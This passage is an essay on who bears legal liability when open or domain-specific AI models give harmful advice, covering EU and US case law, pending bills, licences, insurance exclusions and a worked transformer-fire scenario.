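Courts have usually been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), a reader was hurt after following a newspaper column that mistakenly said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product.

The new Directive keeps this distinction, since its recitals exclude information and include AI systems. A model that recommends a dangerous drug dose could count as either. European courts will have to decide which applies, but the better argument is that the software is defective, because it produced the dose and safer software would have produced a different one.

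In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a US federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that faulty software might be a product too. A domain model that supplies relay settings or insulin doses is more like the chart than the encyclopedia.

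The best-known ruling on generative AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbot, died by suicide. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that its app was software rather than a tangible good. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the design-defect claim proceed. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025) explain in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* that the judge treated the app as a product only where the alleged defect lay in its design.

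That limit matters for domain models because a wrong drug dose, unlike a missing age check, is part of what the chatbot writes as well as part of its design. The ruling was an early decision by one trial court, which later refused to send the question straight to an appeals court, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* notes that it is also unsettled whether the constitutional right to free speech protects a chatbot's output.

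In a pending case closer to medicine, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The suit, filed in California, could help show how courts treat wrong advice.

### Bills that would divide the liability

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley, would classify AI systems as products. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises and unreasonably dangerous defects. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would dismiss the claim against the deployer as long as the developer was in the case and able to pay.

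If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place and could try to recover the money later. This could be a serious risk for a utility that used a system from a small start-up. The bill would also cover financial losses, but only individuals and federal and state attorneys general could sue under it, so a utility might be unable to claim for its own equipment. The bill would make unreasonable limits on liability in developers' contracts with deployers unenforceable.

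The definition of "substantial modification" works poorly for open models. It excludes changes that the developer "authorized or reasonably anticipated", and every developer of open weights expects people to fine-tune them. A deployer that made a model less safe could argue that it had done only what the licence allowed. Its opponent could reply that fine-tuning makes the deployer a developer, because the bill includes fine-tuning in a system's design.

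Senator Lummis's RISE Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2081*, 2025) takes almost the opposite approach. A developer would be immune from liability for errors its product made when a doctor, lawyer or other learned professional used it for a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card and a specification of how the model should behave, tell professionals about its known failures, and update these documents within 30 days of discovering a serious new failure. Immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

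The RISE Act would give developers a strong reason to disclose faults, but it would leave professionals and their insurers with losses that even a careful professional might be unable to prevent. For example, a doctor who can check a dose against a guideline still cannot search the model's weights for a backdoor.

Newer proposals have other targets. A discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would impose a duty of care on both developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) describes a draft from Representative Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that a bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy covers only hacking by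 AI agents.

### What the contracts allow

Open licences are written to leave the user with the loss. The Apache 2.0 licence supplies the work "without warranties or conditions of any kind". A builder may sell its own warranty, but must then cover any liability this creates for the original contributors. A start-up that promises a hospital a safe model is therefore solely responsible for that promise. Meta's Llama 4 licence goes further and requires users to cover claims that arise from their use of the model, even if they offered no warranty.

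Companies that sell access to their own models often give an indemnity, which is a promise to cover a customer's costs if someone else sues. These promises usually cover claims about copyright and other intellectual property. IBM, for example, has offered one for its own Granite models but not for third-party models on the same platform. This distinction makes sense because a seller knows what data it used to train its own model. Because IBM's promise concerns intellectual property, it would not help a hospital whose patient received the wrong dose.

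Most consortium membership agreements are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they cover such losses. The memoranda of understanding that members of the Open Power AI Consortium sign might not cover liability at all. The standard notice in EPRI's technical reports suggests its usual position. It disclaims responsibility for "any damages or other liability whatsoever" that result from using the reports. A utility should not assume that EPRI would accept more responsibility for a model than for a report.

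A consortium could adopt the "knock-for-knock" arrangement used in offshore oil and gas, in which each company pays for damage to its own equipment and injuries to its own staff, whoever caused them. This avoids expensive disputes between members. The members would still have to decide who pays injured outsiders, and the builder would have less reason to prevent damage to other members' equipment.

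### Insurance and AI exclusions

A company's existing insurance may cover an accident involving AI unless the policy excludes it, but such exclusions are becoming more common. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability. It applies to claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", so an engineering firm with that exclusion could lose its cover because one employee consulted a chatbot.

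In Germany, the press release *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) warns of gaps in businesses' insurance cover under the new product liability law. It is addressed to insurance brokers, who benefit from selling more cover, but it is still sensible for businesses to check their policies.

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, the company Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. A builder with good test results should find such a policy easier to buy, but it may not cover a fault that the initial assessment missed.

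A consortium should ask each insurer in writing whether its policy covers wrong advice from the model, injuries to outsiders and damage to members' equipment. It should also ask whether a new model version needs the insurer's approval.

### A destroyed transformer and an injured customer

Suppose a utility asks its AI assistant for the settings of a relay that protects a transformer. The assistant recommends a trip current that is too high, and an engineer enters it without checking the calculation. When a short circuit occurs, the relay reacts too late and the transformer catches fire. Replacing the transformer costs €4 million. A customer who lives next door suffers burns and has losses of €600,000.

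The utility built the assistant on a domain model from a non-profit research institute that coordinates a consortium. A start-up had trained that model for the institute, using an Apache-licensed base model from a large American developer. The wrong setting came from an outdated manual in the domain training data, so this is an introduced risk. All the products are new enough for the EU Directive to apply.

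In the EU, the customer can most easily sue the utility. The utility is probably the assistant's manufacturer because it built the assistant for its own use, which would make it liable even if it chose the model carefully. The customer can also claim from the start-up as the maker of a defective component, and the engineer's mistake does not reduce what the start-up owes. The institute put its name on the model, so it is liable too unless its release was non-commercial. The base developer can argue that the defect arose only after it released the base model, though the customer could reply that the licence authorised the change.

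If the utility pays the customer the full €600,000 and a court holds the utility and the start-up equally responsible, the utility can recover €300,000 from the start-up. It recovers nothing if the start-up is bankrupt, or if the start-up is a small firm and the utility has waived its right to a contribution.

In the United States, the customer would probably have to prove that the utility was careless, and the unchecked calculation is good evidence of that. In some states, a utility's supply terms limit its liability. The start-up could be liable for negligence or, if the court treats the model as a product, for a defect in it. The institute's liability depends partly on whether it had undertaken to test the model. The component rule should protect the base developer. Many states make each defendant pay only its own share of the damages, so the customer could lose half the money if the start-up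 was bankrupt.

Under the EU Directive, the utility cannot recover its own loss, because it is a company and uses the transformer only for business. It could sue the start-up for negligence under national law, but the start-up would blame the engineer's mistake. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive might have made the utility's case easier to prove.

American law reaches a similar result through the economic loss rule. A business generally cannot sue in tort when a product damages only the product itself, and must rely on its contract. The transformer is separate from the software, so the utility could argue that the rule does not apply. Some states apply it anyway if the parties could have foreseen the damage and negotiated over it. In *Detroit Edison v. NABCO* (1994), a federal appeals court applying Michigan law limited a utility to contract claims over a pipe that had exploded at its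 power plant.

The justification is that a utility can bargain over risk, unlike an injured neighbour. It can pay more for a higher liability limit, insure the transformer or choose another supplier. If its support contract with the start-up limits liability to a year's fees of €200,000, the utility will recover at most 5% of the transformer's cost under that contract. If it only downloaded the weights under an "as is" licence, it will probably recover nothing from the model's makers.

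| Party | Customer's injury, EU | Customer's injury, US | Utility's transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Probably not liable, because the fault came later | Probably not liable, under the component rule | Pays nothing under its licence |
| Institute | Liable unless the release was non-commercial | Possibly liable if it undertook to test the model | Pays only if the membership agreement requires it |
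| Start-up | Liable as component maker | Liable if careless, and perhaps for a defective product | Pays up to the limit in any support contract |
| Utility | Liable as the assistant's manufacturer | Liable if careless | Bears the rest, less any insurance payment |

If the base model had already recommended the wrong setting, its developer would be more exposed to liability in the EU. The developer could still argue that nobody is entitled to expect a general model to set relays safely, and that the start-up should have tested this skill before selling its model.

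### Where liability should fall

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. That party then has a financial reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

Suppose 40 utilities use the start-up's model, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of an accident that costs €4.6 million. A €100,000 test that halves the risk for all of them would save

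40 × 0.0025 × €4,600,000 = €460,000

a year. The start-up should therefore run the test. A utility that spent €50,000 on a test of its own would save only €11,500 a year, so it would probably not bother. Yet the start-up's contracts may protect it from most of the cost of destroyed transformers, which weakens its reason to spend the €100,000.

The same principle makes the utility responsible for checking each setting, because its engineers know the equipment. It makes the base developer responsible for backdoors and other faults that are hard to find without the training data.

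Defenders of an exemption for open developers reply that a developer earns nothing from most downloads, does not know who uses the model and cannot recall it. A developer that had to pay for every accident its model caused in a hospital or power grid might stop publishing weights. Consortia would then depend on closed models that they could neither inspect nor keep. An exemption still leaves the injured person with someone to sue, since whoever builds the free model into a commercial product remains liable.

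This argument is strong for universities and volunteers but weaker for large companies that publish weights to win customers, because those companies benefit from the release and can afford insurance. An exemption also moves the cost of an inherited fault to a builder that may have had no realistic way to find it, and a small builder may go bankrupt before paying the people it injured.

Politicians are still arguing about how much liability AI companies should bear. In an October debate in the European Parliament, the Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But fines under the AI Act do not compensate the injured person, so the Act cannot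 replace liability law.

A conditional exemption would be a better compromise than a complete one. The developer of an open model could keep its exemption if it published its tests without filters, disclosed the faults it knew about and warned users when it found new ones. It would lose the exemption if it hid a known danger. Consortia would get information they now struggle to obtain, and developers could meet the conditions without monitoring every user. The company selling the finished product would still have to compensate injured people, so it should carry enough insurance to do so.
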